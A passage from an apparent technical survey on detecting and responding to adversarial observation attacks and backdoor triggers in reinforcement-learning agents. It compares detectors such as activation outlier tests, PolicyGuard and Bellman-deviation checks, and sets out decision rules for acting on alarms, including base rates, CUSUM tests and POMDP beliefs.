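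The attacker used projected gradient descent, which repeats small gradient steps while staying within a limit, to force a chosen action. The three attacks made the car always brake, always accelerate, or keep switching lanes. Pintor and colleagues recorded 500 undisturbed drives and took the activations from one random step of each. They used only these activations, with no examples of attacks, to train eleven standard methods for finding outliers, most of which score a new point by how far it lies from the normal ones.

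The test compared 1,000 normal steps with 1,000 steps from each attack. Pintor and colleagues report the *AUROC*, the area under the curve of true-positive against false-positive rates, which is the probability that a random altered observation scores higher than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Eight of the eleven methods scored 1.00 after rounding on all three attacks. The weakest, which builds a separate histogram for each activation, scored 0.90 to 0.91.

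These near-perfect scores are for the largest perturbation in the study, with a Euclidean length of 3.0. In Pintor and colleagues' formulation, every reading lies between 0 and 1, so a change of that length is at least as large as moving nine readings from one end of their range to the other. Almost any detector should notice a change that large, so the scores are little evidence of how well detectors catch the small alterations that make these attacks worrying.

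Pintor and colleagues also propose a response, a sixth action called "failsafe" that stands for pulling into the emergency lane and stopping. The car takes this action whenever the detector's score crosses the threshold. With the threshold set to flag 10% of clean observations, crash rates under attack fell sharply, and this test did include smaller perturbations.

However, the simulated car never pulled over. When the alarm sounded, Pintor and colleagues ended the scenario and counted no crash. This assumes that the car can always reach the emergency lane safely in traffic, even though its readings may be false. False alarms are also a problem. A drive lasts up to 40 steps, so if the detector wrongly flagged each step with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, more than 98% of full-length undisturbed drives would end in an emergency stop. In practice, false alarms probably cluster,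 which would lower that figure, but Pintor and colleagues report no results for normal driving with the detector switched on.

The policy network's activations allow a fast response because the network already computes them to choose an action. The only extra work is the outlier test, so the detector can raise an alarm in the same step. The detector needs access to these activations, but not to the policy's gradients.

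### Unfamiliar combinations of observation and action

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) presents a detector for backdoors, in which a trigger makes a sabotaged policy misbehave. The detector scores each step by how unfamiliar the observation and the chosen action are together, without needing the policy's weights, gradients or action probabilities.

The score comes from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that attaches a variance to every prediction. The variance is small close to the data used to fit the model and large far away from it. Guo and Huang collect 20,000 episodes in a clean environment and fit the model to predict each episode's final reward, but for detection they ignore the prediction and keep only the variance. For a new combination x of observation and action, its main part is

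k(x, x) − k(x, Z) K⁻¹ k(Z, x).

The function k measures similarity, Z is a set of points that summarise the clean data, and K holds the similarities among those points. The second term cancels most of the first when x resembles the clean data, but is close to zero when x resembles nothing in Z, which leaves the variance high. A further term accounts for uncertainty about the model's values at Z.

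The model takes whole episodes as input, but an alarm at step 50 of 200 has to be raised before the remaining 150 steps happen. PolicyGuard therefore keeps the 50 real steps, appends steps 51 to 200 from a stored clean episode and computes the variance at step 50. It repeats this with many stored episodes and averages the middle half of the results. Detection got worse with fewer than 64 stored episodes.

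Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on two kinds of trigger. In three Atari games, the trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in a corner of the screen, and PolicyGuard's AUROC averaged 0.856. In four simulated contests between two agents, the trigger was a particular series of moves by the opponent, and the AUROC averaged 0.859. STRIP, an older detector from image classification, did better on the Atari games, at 0.900, but it needs the policy's action probabilities.

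STRIP failed when Guo and Huang built the backdoor differently, using a line of ordinary program code that switches the agent to a second, harmful policy whenever the trigger appears. STRIP's AUROC dropped to 0.482, no better than guessing, while PolicyGuard's was 0.868. This makes sense because PolicyGuard examines the agent's actions, whatever causes them.

An AUROC of 0.86 is a weak basis for acting on single steps. Against Q-Inception, a backdoor attack from 2025, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. At those rates, if the trigger is present on one step in a hundred, only about 7% of alarms are correct. Guo and Huang prove, under their assumptions, that triggered steps have a higher average score than clean ones, but false alarms can still be common even when the averages differ.

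Guo and Huang write about early intervention and preventing backdoored behaviour, but their main experiments measure only detection, not what happens if the agent changes its action after an alarm. There would be time to intervene, because PolicyGuard can score an action after the policy chooses it and before the agent carries it out. The choice of response depends on the trigger. A clean estimate of the screen might remove a patch of pixels, but not an opponent's real movement.

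### Rewards that do not add up

None of the detectors described so far uses the agent's rewards after deployment. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses one that does. The attacker in this paper is more powerful than one limited to small changes in the readings. After eavesdropping for a while, the attacker takes over the link between the machine and its controller and steers the machine towards failure. Meanwhile, the attacker uses its own model of how the machine behaves to send the controller invented readings of a system that is running normally.

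The detector relies on the Bellman equation, according to which an action's value equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. At each step it computes the *Bellman deviation*

d = Q̂(s, a) − r − γV̂(s′),

where Q̂ and V̂ are the agent's learned estimates and s′ is the next state reported to it. A single deviation means little because rewards and transitions are random. The detector therefore averages d over all visits to the same state and action. If the readings are true and the agent has learned well, the averages approach zero. If the attacker's model is wrong, the reported next states have the wrong average value and d drifts.

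Let ε̄ be an upper limit on the error in Q̂. Rani and Franceschetti prove that without an attack, no average can exceed (1 + γ)ε̄ in the long run, so they use that as the threshold. Under attack, every average is at least Φ − (1 + γ)ε̄. Here Φ is the smallest shift in expected reward and discounted value that the attacker's errors cause at any combination of state and action. The detector can therefore guarantee to catch the attack without false alarms if

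Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε̄.

With γ = 0.99 and Q̂ accurate to within 0.5, Φ must exceed 1.99. Rani and Franceschetti call this an information advantage, because the agent has to know its environment better than the attacker does. They also prove that the agent needs training time proportional to the time the attacker spends eavesdropping, and that no detector can improve on this rate.

The guarantee requires strong conditions. Because Φ is a minimum, it is zero if the attacker models even one state-action pair perfectly, although the detector might still raise an alarm based on other pairs. The proof also assumes a finite set of states that the agent visits repeatedly, but a robot reading 48 continuous numbers almost never receives exactly the same observation twice. Since the alarm depends on long averages, it comes too late to correct an action. It could still justify disconnecting the controller and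 inspecting the machine, and an engineer could start with the state-action pairs that have the worst averages.

### Detectors of anything unusual

Much of the recent work is on detecting *out-of-distribution* conditions rather than attacks. These conditions are anything unlike the agent's training experience, such as a failing sensor or a change in the machine's weight. The same detectors could also flag an altered observation. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight such detectors on nine kinds of artificial anomaly in LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a small spacecraft.

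The simplest measures how far an observation or a transition lies from the clean average, relative to how much each quantity normally varies. Another trains several models to predict the next state and treats disagreement among them as a warning. The cumulative-sum detector, which dates from 1954, is the most interesting for timing. At each step it updates a running total,

g = max(0, g_previous + e − ν − k),

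where e is some measure of error, ν is its normal average and k is a small allowance. Suppose k is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when g reaches 5. An attack that raises e by 1 at every step adds 0.5 each time and sets off the alarm after ten steps. An attack that raises e by 3 on a single step lifts g to 2.5, after which it drains away. The method suits lasting changes and tends to miss isolated ones. When it does raise an alarm, the last step at which g was zero gives a rough date for the start of the trouble, which would help an agent decide how much of its recent memory to discard.

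Mittag and colleagues found that several detectors were very accurate on altered observations and on sudden changes of conditions. Delayed observations and changes in how the environment reacts to the agent's actions were difficult to detect. The researchers compared each anomalous score with clean scores from the same moment of an episode. Without this comparison, a detector whose score always climbs during a landing would look good at finding anomalies that begin late.

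The good results on altered observations don't carry over to attacks, because Mittag and colleagues didn't design the alterations to fool the policy. They also made the alterations by editing recordings after the flight, so the agent never acted on an altered reading and the spacecraft never went off course as it might in a real attack.

Other recent work suggests that simple signals do well. *DEEDEE* (2025) replaces the hundreds of hand-made features of an earlier detector with two, and needs much less computation. It attributes the success of these two features to many kinds of anomaly affecting an agent's trajectory in related ways. This helps detection but makes a false reading harder to tell from a real shove to the agent. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a more elaborate signal, which compares how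 likely a transition is forwards with how likely it is in reverse. The comparison brought no benefit, and the forward likelihood alone raised alarms sooner.

Wu and colleagues describe two further detectors. One, for robot path planning, learns the main directions in which normal planning data vary and flags data that stray from them. The other separates high-frequency patterns typical of an attack from the rest of the observation, and responds by adding noise to the network's internal features and using earlier states. The survey reports good results for both but gives no detection rates.

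None of these newer studies repeats the 2023 test of the curvature detector against small, optimised changes to single observations. PolicyGuard addresses planted triggers, Rani and Franceschetti study wholesale replacement of the readings, and Mittag and colleagues study faults. The 2023 results are still the most detailed evidence on small changes to single observations.

### What each signal offers a response

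Three more signals give an agent something it can act on. *Prediction mismatch* compares the observation with a forecast made from earlier ones, and *reconstruction error* compares it with a copy made by a network trained only on normal observations. The *advantage* of an action is its estimated value minus the value of the state, so it directly measures how much return a bad choice loses.

| Signal | What it needs while the agent runs | Earliest alarm | What a response could use |
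|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen) | Policy weights and one gradient per step | Same step, before the action | The suspect observation, with no replacement for it |
| Action habits (Tekgul and colleagues) | The agent's actions | About 100 steps in Breakout, 600 in Pong | A warning about the whole episode |
| Activations (Pintor and colleagues) | The network's internal values | Same step, before the action | The suspect observation, with no replacement for it |
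| Unfamiliar behaviour (Guo and Huang) | Observations, chosen actions and stored clean episodes | Same step, once the policy has chosen | A suspect action to block |
| Bellman deviation (Rani and Franceschetti) | Rewards and learned action values | After many visits to the same state and action | A warning about the sensor link, and the states where the values fail to add up |
| Cumulative sum (Mittag and colleagues) | Any running measure of error | Several steps into a lasting change | A rough starting date for the trouble |
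| Prediction mismatch | Recent observations and actions, and a model that forecasts the next observation | Same step, before the action | A forecast to act on |
| Reconstruction error | A network trained to copy clean observations | Same step, before the action | A reconstructed observation to act on |
| Advantage | Learned values, and in some versions the next reward | Same step, or one step later if it uses the reward | An estimate of the return at stake |

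## When does an alarm justify a different action?

Suppose a detector on the walking robot has just raised an alarm. The controller can follow its normal policy or respond, for example by planting all four feet for a moment. Planting the feet may prevent a fall if the reading is false, but it interrupts the robot's stride for nothing if the reading is accurate. The better choice depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm each mistake would do.

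### The rule for one alarm

Let p be the probability that the observation is altered, given the alarm. Let G be the return that the response gains if the observation is altered, and C the return that it loses if the observation is clean. On average, responding changes the return by pG − (1 − p)C. When G is positive, responding is worthwhile if

p / (1 − p) > C / G.

The left side is the odds of an attack. If a response gains 20 points during an attack and loses 5 otherwise, C/G is 0.25, and the agent should respond when p exceeds 0.2.

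Doctors face the same choice when a diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits Pauker and Kassirer with the medical version of the rule, which is to treat the patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the harm of treating someone who isn't. *Decision curve analysis revisited* writes the rule in terms of odds, as above.

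Chow's rule, from 1970, is the equivalent for image classifiers that can refuse to answer. A wrong label has a loss of 1, a right label has a loss of 0, and refusing has a loss of c. The classifier should refuse when the probability that its best label is wrong is at least c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two labels and c = 0.2, where the classifier refuses whenever the probability of the first label is between 0.2 and 0.8. Chow's rule is a special case of the rule for alarms, because refusing reduces the loss by 1 − c if the label would have been wrong and increases it by c if the label would have been right.

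*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of refusing vary from one input to the next, which is closer to an agent's situation. For a given input, though, the cost is the same whether or not the label was right. An agent's response may work well on an altered observation and badly on a clean one, so the agent needs both G and C.

### What the gain and the loss include

Let a be the action that the normal policy chooses from the received observation, and let r be the response. Then

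G = average of Q(s, r) − Q(s, a), if the observation is altered,

C = average of Q(s, a) − Q(s, r), if it is clean.

The averages run over the true states s that the agent might be in.

Both quantities depend heavily on the state. In the earlier example, a false reading lost the robot about one point in mid-stride but nearly all 100 when its weight was on one leg. Suppose planting the feet always loses 2 points and always prevents the damage. In mid-stride G is −1, so the robot should carry on even if it is certain of an attack. With its weight on one leg, G is about 97, and the robot should respond if p is above roughly 2%.

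G and C also depend on what happens later. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, an action's value already includes the effect of continued attacks. Suppose the robot plants its feet in time, but the detector misses another false reading from the attacker at the next step and the robot falls. The response has then gained about one point instead of 97. An engineer who measures G in simulation should leave the attacker and the whole defence running after the response, because switching the attacker off after one step would make almost any response look good.

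It is also easy to count the harm twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that this can happen in medicine when doctors define a disease by the outcome that the treatment should prevent. Something similar can happen with altered observations. Suppose 40% of the altered observations that raise alarms would change the agent's action, and responding gains nothing on the rest. If p covers every altered observation but G is calculated only from those that change the action, the benefit of responding is overstated by a factor of 2.5. An attack can be defined either way, as long as p and G are based on the same definition.

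### How common attacks are

Bayes' theorem gives the odds of an attack after an alarm:

p / (1 − p) = [π / (1 − π)] × [true-positive rate / false-positive rate].

Here π is the *base rate*, the share of steps that the attacker alters. With a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, an alarm makes the odds that a step was altered 90 times higher, but whether those odds justify a different action depends on π.

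| Share of steps attacked | p after an alarm | Gain needed per point of possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0009 | 1,111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.08 | 11.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If the attacker alters one step in 1,000, more than nine in ten alarms are false, and a response is worthwhile only if its benefit when an alarm is true is over 11 times its harm when an alarm is false. At the attack ratio of one half that Lin and colleagues used, almost any helpful response is worthwhile, so their test provides little evidence about whether to respond where attacks are rare.

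Computer security researchers faced this problem in the 1990s. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million events a day, twenty of which come from two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusive event needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The true-positive rate matters much less. Reducing it from 100% to 70% lowers the share of real alarms from about 66% to 58% when the false-positive rate is one in 100,000. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore them all. A program won't learn to ignore them, but it will incur C every time it responds to a false alarm.

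Axelsson calls his probabilities subjective, and the base rate for a robot is even harder to know because an attacker chooses when to strike. Attacks probably come in bursts, so a lifetime average is too low once a burst has begun. Attackers may also strike when a wrong action does most damage, which raises π and G together. An engineer who doesn't know the true rate can start from the break-even rate instead. With C at 2 and G at 97, responding to an alarm breaks even when the attacker alters about one step in 4,400, and the engineer can often judge whether the true rate could plausibly be that high when the robot's weight is on one leg.

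Using the detector's score instead of a yes-or-no alarm gives a better estimate of p, because a score far above the threshold is usually stronger evidence of an attack than one just above it. The factor of 90 then becomes f₁(x)/f₀(x), the likelihood of the score x under attack divided by its likelihood on clean data. Clean runs provide f₀, but f₁ is much harder to estimate. *Reinforcement Learning Design for Quickest Change Detection* (2024) acknowledges that engineers may understand a system well before a computer attack but can't expect to fully understand its behaviour afterwards. Errors in these estimates matter because Chow's rule performs badly when the estimated probabilities are far off, as shown in work by Fumera and colleagues cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010).

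### A threshold for each response

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector raises about ten false alarms in 1,000 clean steps. If the first alarm ends the episode and the errors are independent, the chance of completing a clean 1,000-step episode is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so nearly every one ends early. To end only 1% of them early, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000.

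Now suppose the agent responds by replacing the one suspect observation with an estimate. If each unnecessary replacement lowers the return by 0.1 points, ten of them lower it by one point in an episode worth 1,000. A 1% false-positive rate is therefore acceptable for this response, although it is too high for the first.

False alarms are rarely independent, since an unusual patch of ground can make many successive readings look odd. Suppose 1% of clean steps raise a false alarm, and these alarms come in runs of about 20 steps. A run then begins about once every 2,000 clean steps. Ending the episode at the first alarm would cut short about 39% of clean episodes, which is still far too many, though independent alarms would cut short nearly all of them. Clustering makes it riskier, however, to replace flagged observations, because one missing observation is easy to fill in from its neighbours,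 but twenty in a row leave the robot acting on guesses for 0.4 seconds.

An engineer can avoid assuming independence by setting the threshold from whole runs. In the simplest version, the engineer records 99 clean runs, notes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the fifth highest of these 99 scores. A new clean run then has at most a 5% chance of raising any false alarm, if it comes from the same source as the others. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies a more refined version to robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. One group of successful runs gives the normal score at each moment, and a second group shows how far a run may stray from it, so the threshold can rise and fall during the task. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many real failures the monitor will catch.

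*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) uses a monitor that switches control to a fallback when the robot's perception becomes unreliable. Always triggering the fallback would be safe but would needlessly disrupt normal operation. The method therefore calibrates the monitor's threshold on runs in which the true state is known, so that the monitor very probably triggers the fallback when perception fails, checking the whole run instead of a single step. The guarantee applies to failures like those in the calibration runs, and an attacker could cause different ones.

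None of the detectors of altered observations described so far has a threshold based on the consequences of a response. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen fix a false-positive rate, and Tekgul and colleagues choose the threshold that best balances precision and recall. Mittag and colleagues set the threshold for one of the detectors they compare at the highest score in a held-out set of clean transitions, and note that they did not tune this rule for speed or catching more anomalies. These are reasonable ways to compare detectors, but someone who deploys one will need to choose the threshold again.

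### Evidence from several steps

When one alarm is too weak to justify a drastic response, the agent can wait for more evidence. The cumulative-sum test described earlier does this, and its standard form adds up log-likelihood ratios:

W_new = max(0, W_old + ℓ), where ℓ = log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)].

On average, ℓ is negative on clean data and positive during an attack. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold b.

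Suppose the detector outputs only "alarm" or "no alarm", with the same true- and false-positive rates as before, and the attacker alters every observation once the attack begins. Each alarm adds log 90, or 4.5, to the running sum, and each step without one subtracts 2.3. For the sum to cross the threshold b by mistake about once in 100,000 steps, which is 33 minutes of walking, b should be about log 100,000, or 11.5. Three alarms in a row are then enough to cross the threshold.

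If the attacker alters only a random quarter of the observations, the detector raises an alarm on about 23% of steps. With ℓ recalculated for this attack, each alarm adds 3.1 to the total and each step without one subtracts 0.25. The total rises by 0.54 a step on average, so it reaches b after about 21 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the general formula. If α is the rate of false alarms per step, the average delay is about

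|log α| / D,

where D is the average of ℓ once the change has happened. In the long run, as α becomes small, no test can do better. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the false-alarm rate, going from one false alarm in 1,000 steps to one in a million only doubles it. Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with noisy data whose mean shifts slightly at step 500. With b = 2, the test detects the shift 60 steps late. With b = 1 it would react faster, but it raises a false alarm at step 112.

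These results assume that observations are independent and that the engineer knows the distributions before and after the change. But a robot's readings depend on one another, and an attacker may vary the attack. If one false alarm is usually followed by another, the second alarm adds much less than 4.5 to the evidence, and a test that ignores this will overstate the evidence.

Some evidence suggests that accumulating detector scores over time helps reinforcement-learning agents. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on noise in which each error resembles earlier ones, like the distortion from dust on a lens. The leading detectors, which score one transition at a time, missed it. The paper introduced a detector that extracts statistics, such as the number of peaks, from a series of observations. Feeding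 its scores into a cumulative-sum test significantly reduced the number of steps needed to raise an alarm. But the noise was not designed to mislead the policy or keep the running total low.

Accumulating evidence does not help against an attacker who needs only one false observation. In the quarter-rate example, a single alarm raises the total by 3.1, far below the threshold of 11.5. For this case, Xie and colleagues describe the Shewhart chart, which compares only the latest log-likelihood ratio with a threshold. For a given false-alarm rate, it has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. An agent can run both tests, making a minor response to a single alarm and a more disruptive one when the running total crosses its threshold.

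### Milder and more drastic responses

Suppose the robot has three possible responses, with these illustrative gains and losses compared with following the normal policy:

| Response | Gain if altered | Loss if clean | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the observation | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.20 |
| Slow down and widen the stance | 30 | 5 | 0.20 to 0.79 |
| Lie down and shut off | 45 | 60 | above 0.79 |

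The last column comes from calculating pG − (1 − p)C for every response and choosing the one with the highest value. Each response has to beat the other responses as well as the normal policy. Lying down becomes better than walking on when p passes 0.57, but slowing down is better still until p reaches 0.79. If each response were compared only with the normal policy, the robot would shut off too early.

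The most complete example of a graded rule learned from alerts comes from network security. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) models a defender who sees only counts of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts, not the intruder. An intrusion has a 1% chance of beginning in each 30-second step. The defender can take up to three actions, in a fixed order. The first revokes all user certificates, the second blocks the internet addresses that the detection system has flagged, and the third blocks all incoming traffic, which stops the intruder but also cuts off every customer.

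Hammar and Stadler prove that the best policy is to track the probability of an intrusion and take the next action when that probability passes a threshold. The thresholds never decrease from one action to the next, so blocking all traffic requires at least as much certainty as revoking certificates. With several actions, the proof also requires, roughly, that higher counts always be stronger evidence of an intrusion. The earlier *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) gives the result for a single action, and *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) restates it for several actions.

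Learning the response rule therefore only requires finding three thresholds. The algorithm shifts each threshold randomly up or down by a small amount, runs one simulated episode with the shifted values and another with the opposite shifts, and moves the thresholds towards whichever values did better. It repeats this until the thresholds settle. The simulation draws its alert counts from 21,000 steps recorded on an emulated network. Hammar and Stadler report that their algorithm outperformed leading algorithms on their problem.

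The same method could tune thresholds for a robot, but the experiment differs from that case in two important ways. Its intruders are static attackers that follow fixed scripts, and the value of each defensive action depends only on whether an intrusion is under way and how many actions remain. A robot's thresholds would also have to change during each stride, because planting the feet does little harm at some moments and is dangerous at others.

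Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier design for altered observations, in which a master agent detects the attacker and learns online to switch between several policies. This design is closer to the problem a robot faces, but it chooses among whole policies and doesn't set a threshold for each response.

### Returning to normal control

Hammar and Stadler's defender never undoes an action, but a robot that has slowed down should eventually speed up again. Speeding up as soon as the alarm stops is a poor rule, because a detector that misses one in ten altered observations will often raise no alarm for a step in the middle of an attack. The robot would then switch back and forth between speeds, and each switch could unbalance it.

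The ordinary cumulative-sum test has the opposite problem, because it resets slowly after an attack. Suppose the attacker alters a quarter of the observations for 1,000 steps. The running total climbs to about 536. When the attack ends, the total falls by only 0.22 a step, so it needs about 2,400 clean steps, or 49 seconds, to return to zero.

Lau and Gandy (2012), in *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts*, fix this by putting an upper limit h on the total:

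W_new = min(h, max(0, W_old + ℓ)).

The method was developed for cases such as monitoring hospitals, which can't be reset like a machine when their performance seems to deteriorate. The test signals "changed" when the total reaches an upper threshold and "normal" when it drops to a lower one. Between the two it gives no signal, and a robot could stay in its current mode. With a limit of 16, an alarm at 11.5 and a return to normal at 4, the robot would resume walking after about 54 clean steps on average, or just over a second.

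For data that switch repeatedly between two known distributions, Lau and Gandy prove that such a test gives the shortest possible worst-case average delay in both directions, for given limits on false signals. To avoid assuming which condition holds at the start, they run two copies of the total, one from zero and one from h, which eventually merge. In 10,000 simulated runs, a wider gap between the thresholds produced fewer false signals but also fewer correct ones.

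The gap between the two thresholds should depend on how bad each mistake is. Returning to normal control during an attack risks another fall, while staying in the safe mode too long only makes the robot slow. If a fall is much worse, the lower threshold should be very low. But a detector calibrated on normal walking may flag the fallback policy's readings as anomalous. The total could then stay high after the attack ends, and the robot would never resume its normal gait. The engineer therefore also needs clean data from the fallback mode to calibrate the detector. An attacker could also pause until normal control returns and then attack again, or provoke false alarms to keep the robot slow.

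### Acting on a belief

All of these rules are simplified solutions to one larger problem, the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the state directly. Here the hidden state has two parts: the physical state s, and a variable m for what the attacker is doing. The agent keeps a *belief* b(s, m), a probability for every combination of the two. After an action a and a new observation o (which can include the detector's score), it updates the belief:

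b_new(s′, m′) ∝ P(o | s′, m′) · Σ P(s′, m′ | s, m, a) · b(s, m).

The sum over all s and m predicts where the system has gone. The first factor then gives more weight to the states that explain the new observation well. Finally, the agent rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

A small version tracks only whether an attack is under way. Suppose an attack begins with probability 0.001 at each step and then alters every observation. With the usual detector, an alarm at the first step of an episode raises the belief that an attack is under way from 0.001 to 0.08. A second alarm on the next step raises it to 0.89, while no alarm on that step lowers it to 0.01. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) likewise uses a detector's false-positive and false-negative probabilities to describe what a defender can observe.

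The policy then maps beliefs to actions, and the best policy maximises expected future return. Unlike a rule for a single alarm, it can choose actions to gain information. For example, the robot might shift its weight slightly and check whether the knee reading changes as predicted before deciding whether to trust the sensor. The policy also accounts for how a response now affects which responses are available later.

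Researchers still use this formulation. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) applies it to the computers that control industrial equipment, where the defender has to infer an attacker's progress from network measurements. But solving the problem exactly is rarely possible, for two reasons.

One difficulty is the size of the problem. Hammar and Stadler point out that solving a POMDP exactly by dynamic programming is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient general solution. Their problem is manageable because the belief is a single number between 0 and 1. For the walking robot, dividing each of the 48 readings into just ten levels would give 10⁴⁸ possible states, and the belief would have to include a probability for every combination of state and value of m.

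The agent also needs a model of the attacker. Using the factor P(o | s′, m′) requires knowing how likely each false observation is and assuming that these probabilities stay fixed. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) explains that an attacker can instead adapt to the agent's policy. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues say that a POMDP can't describe a worst-case attacker. It can describe one fixed attack strategy, or a mixture of strategies with known probabilities. If the agent's model of the attacker is wrong, the agent may be confident in a false belief even when it computes that belief exactly.

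Schott and colleagues write that researchers usually give the policy a history of observations in place of the hidden state. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can limit the damage from a single false observation because it also uses earlier ones. If trained against attacks, it might learn to weigh evidence and change its behaviour without a separate detector. An engineer would then have no explicit p or threshold to adjust when the harm from a fall changes, and would probably have to retrain the network.

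## Can the agent act on an estimate of the true observation?

The walking robot can't keep a probability for every possible state, but a single good estimate may be enough. The agent can estimate the true observation and give this estimate, ô, to its usual policy, so that it takes the action π(ô) instead of π(o). The policy doesn't change, and the agent still has an action to take at every step. If the estimate is accurate, a false alarm does little harm, because the policy chooses nearly the same action as it would from the clean observation.

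Earlier observations show roughly where the robot should be now, and the received observation limits where the true values can be, even during an attack. Suppose the robot forecasts a knee angle of 0.56 radians and receives a reading of 0.62, and the attacker can shift readings by at most 0.03. The true angle must be between 0.59 and 0.65. The forecast is therefore at least 0.03 too low, and the best estimate is 0.59, the value in that range closest to the forecast.

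### Forecasting the current frame

Lin and colleagues relied on the past alone. The forecasting network in their 2017 detector, which they call a visual foresight module, also gives the agent a frame to act on. Each step goes like this:

1. The network takes the last few frames and the agent's actions, and produces a forecast x̂ of the current frame.
2. The policy computes its action probabilities twice, from the received frame x and from x̂.
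3. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.
4. If the sum exceeds a threshold H, the agent takes its action from π(x̂). Otherwise it follows π(x) as usual.

Suppose a Pong agent gives "up", "stay" and "down" probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 from the received frame, but 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 from the forecast. The distance between the two distributions is 1.4 out of a possible 2, which would raise an alarm at almost any threshold.

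Comparing actions instead of pixels prevents a blurred forecast of the scoreboard from causing trouble. But it also makes false alarms more harmful, because the two sets of action probabilities differ on a clean frame only if the forecast is wrong about something that matters to the policy, such as the position of the ball. The agent then discards an accurate frame and acts on a forecast that has the ball in the wrong place. An engineer who calculates C, the return lost by responding to a clean observation, should therefore average over only the clean frames that raise false alarms.

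Lin and colleagues trained one forecasting network for each of five Atari games: Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. They recorded a million frames per game from agents that took a random action 30% of the time, so the recordings include positions that a good player rarely reaches. Each network learned to predict one step ahead, then three, then five.

The attacker used the fast gradient sign method, a repeated version of it, or an attack by Carlini and Wagner. No pixel could change by more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image. The attack ratio ranged from 0 to 1, and each score was the average of five trials.

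Agents that acted on the forecast kept performing well even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames, while agents that took a random action after each alarm did not. Both used the same detector, so the difference must come from how they responded. A random action stops the attacker from choosing what the agent does, and flipping a coin was a sensible defence in the earlier three-state example. But these games offer between 3 and 18 actions, and an agent whose paddle is about to miss the ball has to take a particular one. If the attacker alters every frame, a perfect detector raises an alarm on every frame, so an agent that responds to alarms randomly plays the whole game at random.

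The forecast has to be accurate. In Pong, Lin and colleagues saved the forecasting network at six points in its training, from 40,000 to 640,000 iterations, and found that more accurate forecasts gave better detection. They did not report how accuracy affected the agent's score when it acted on the forecasts. Accuracy probably matters even more in that case, because a rough forecast may be enough to detect that the received frame has changed the agent's action, but the agent also has to choose its moves from the forecast.

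A forecast also misses anything the past doesn't determine. If an enemy appears at random during an attack, the agent acts as if the enemy weren't there. Lin and colleagues expected their method to suit games and controlled settings such as indoor robots, but considered unconstrained real-world scenes much harder because the immediate future is so uncertain.

### Repairing the received observation

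*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) estimates the true observation from the received observation as well as the past, in simulated walking and running machines. When a detector raises an alarm, the policy acts on the output of a separate *denoiser*, which tries to undo the attacker's changes. Otherwise the policy acts on the received observation.

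The detector and the denoiser are both recurrent variational autoencoders. The encoder reads the sequence of observations so far and outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve. The network draws a short list of numbers z from that curve, and the decoder turns z back into an observation. The detector's training maximises

E[log p(o | z)] − KL(q(z | o, h) ‖ p₀(z)),

where h is what the network remembers of earlier observations. The first term rewards an accurate copy of the observation. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that keeps the encoder's curve q close to a reference curve p₀, whose centre the network can learn to move. As with the image autoencoder described earlier, the detector trains only on normal data, so a bad copy suggests an attack. It raises an alarm when the largest error in any single reading exceeds a threshold:

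max over i of |oᵢ − o′ᵢ| > C_anomaly,

where o′ is the copy. One false knee reading can therefore raise an alarm even if the other 47 readings are accurate.

The denoiser has almost the same objective, but its input may be an altered observation while its target is always the true one. Xiong and colleagues also describe an optional penalty for errors that affect the action. For a policy that always picks one definite action, the penalty is

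‖π(den(ô_adv)) − π(den(o))‖₂,

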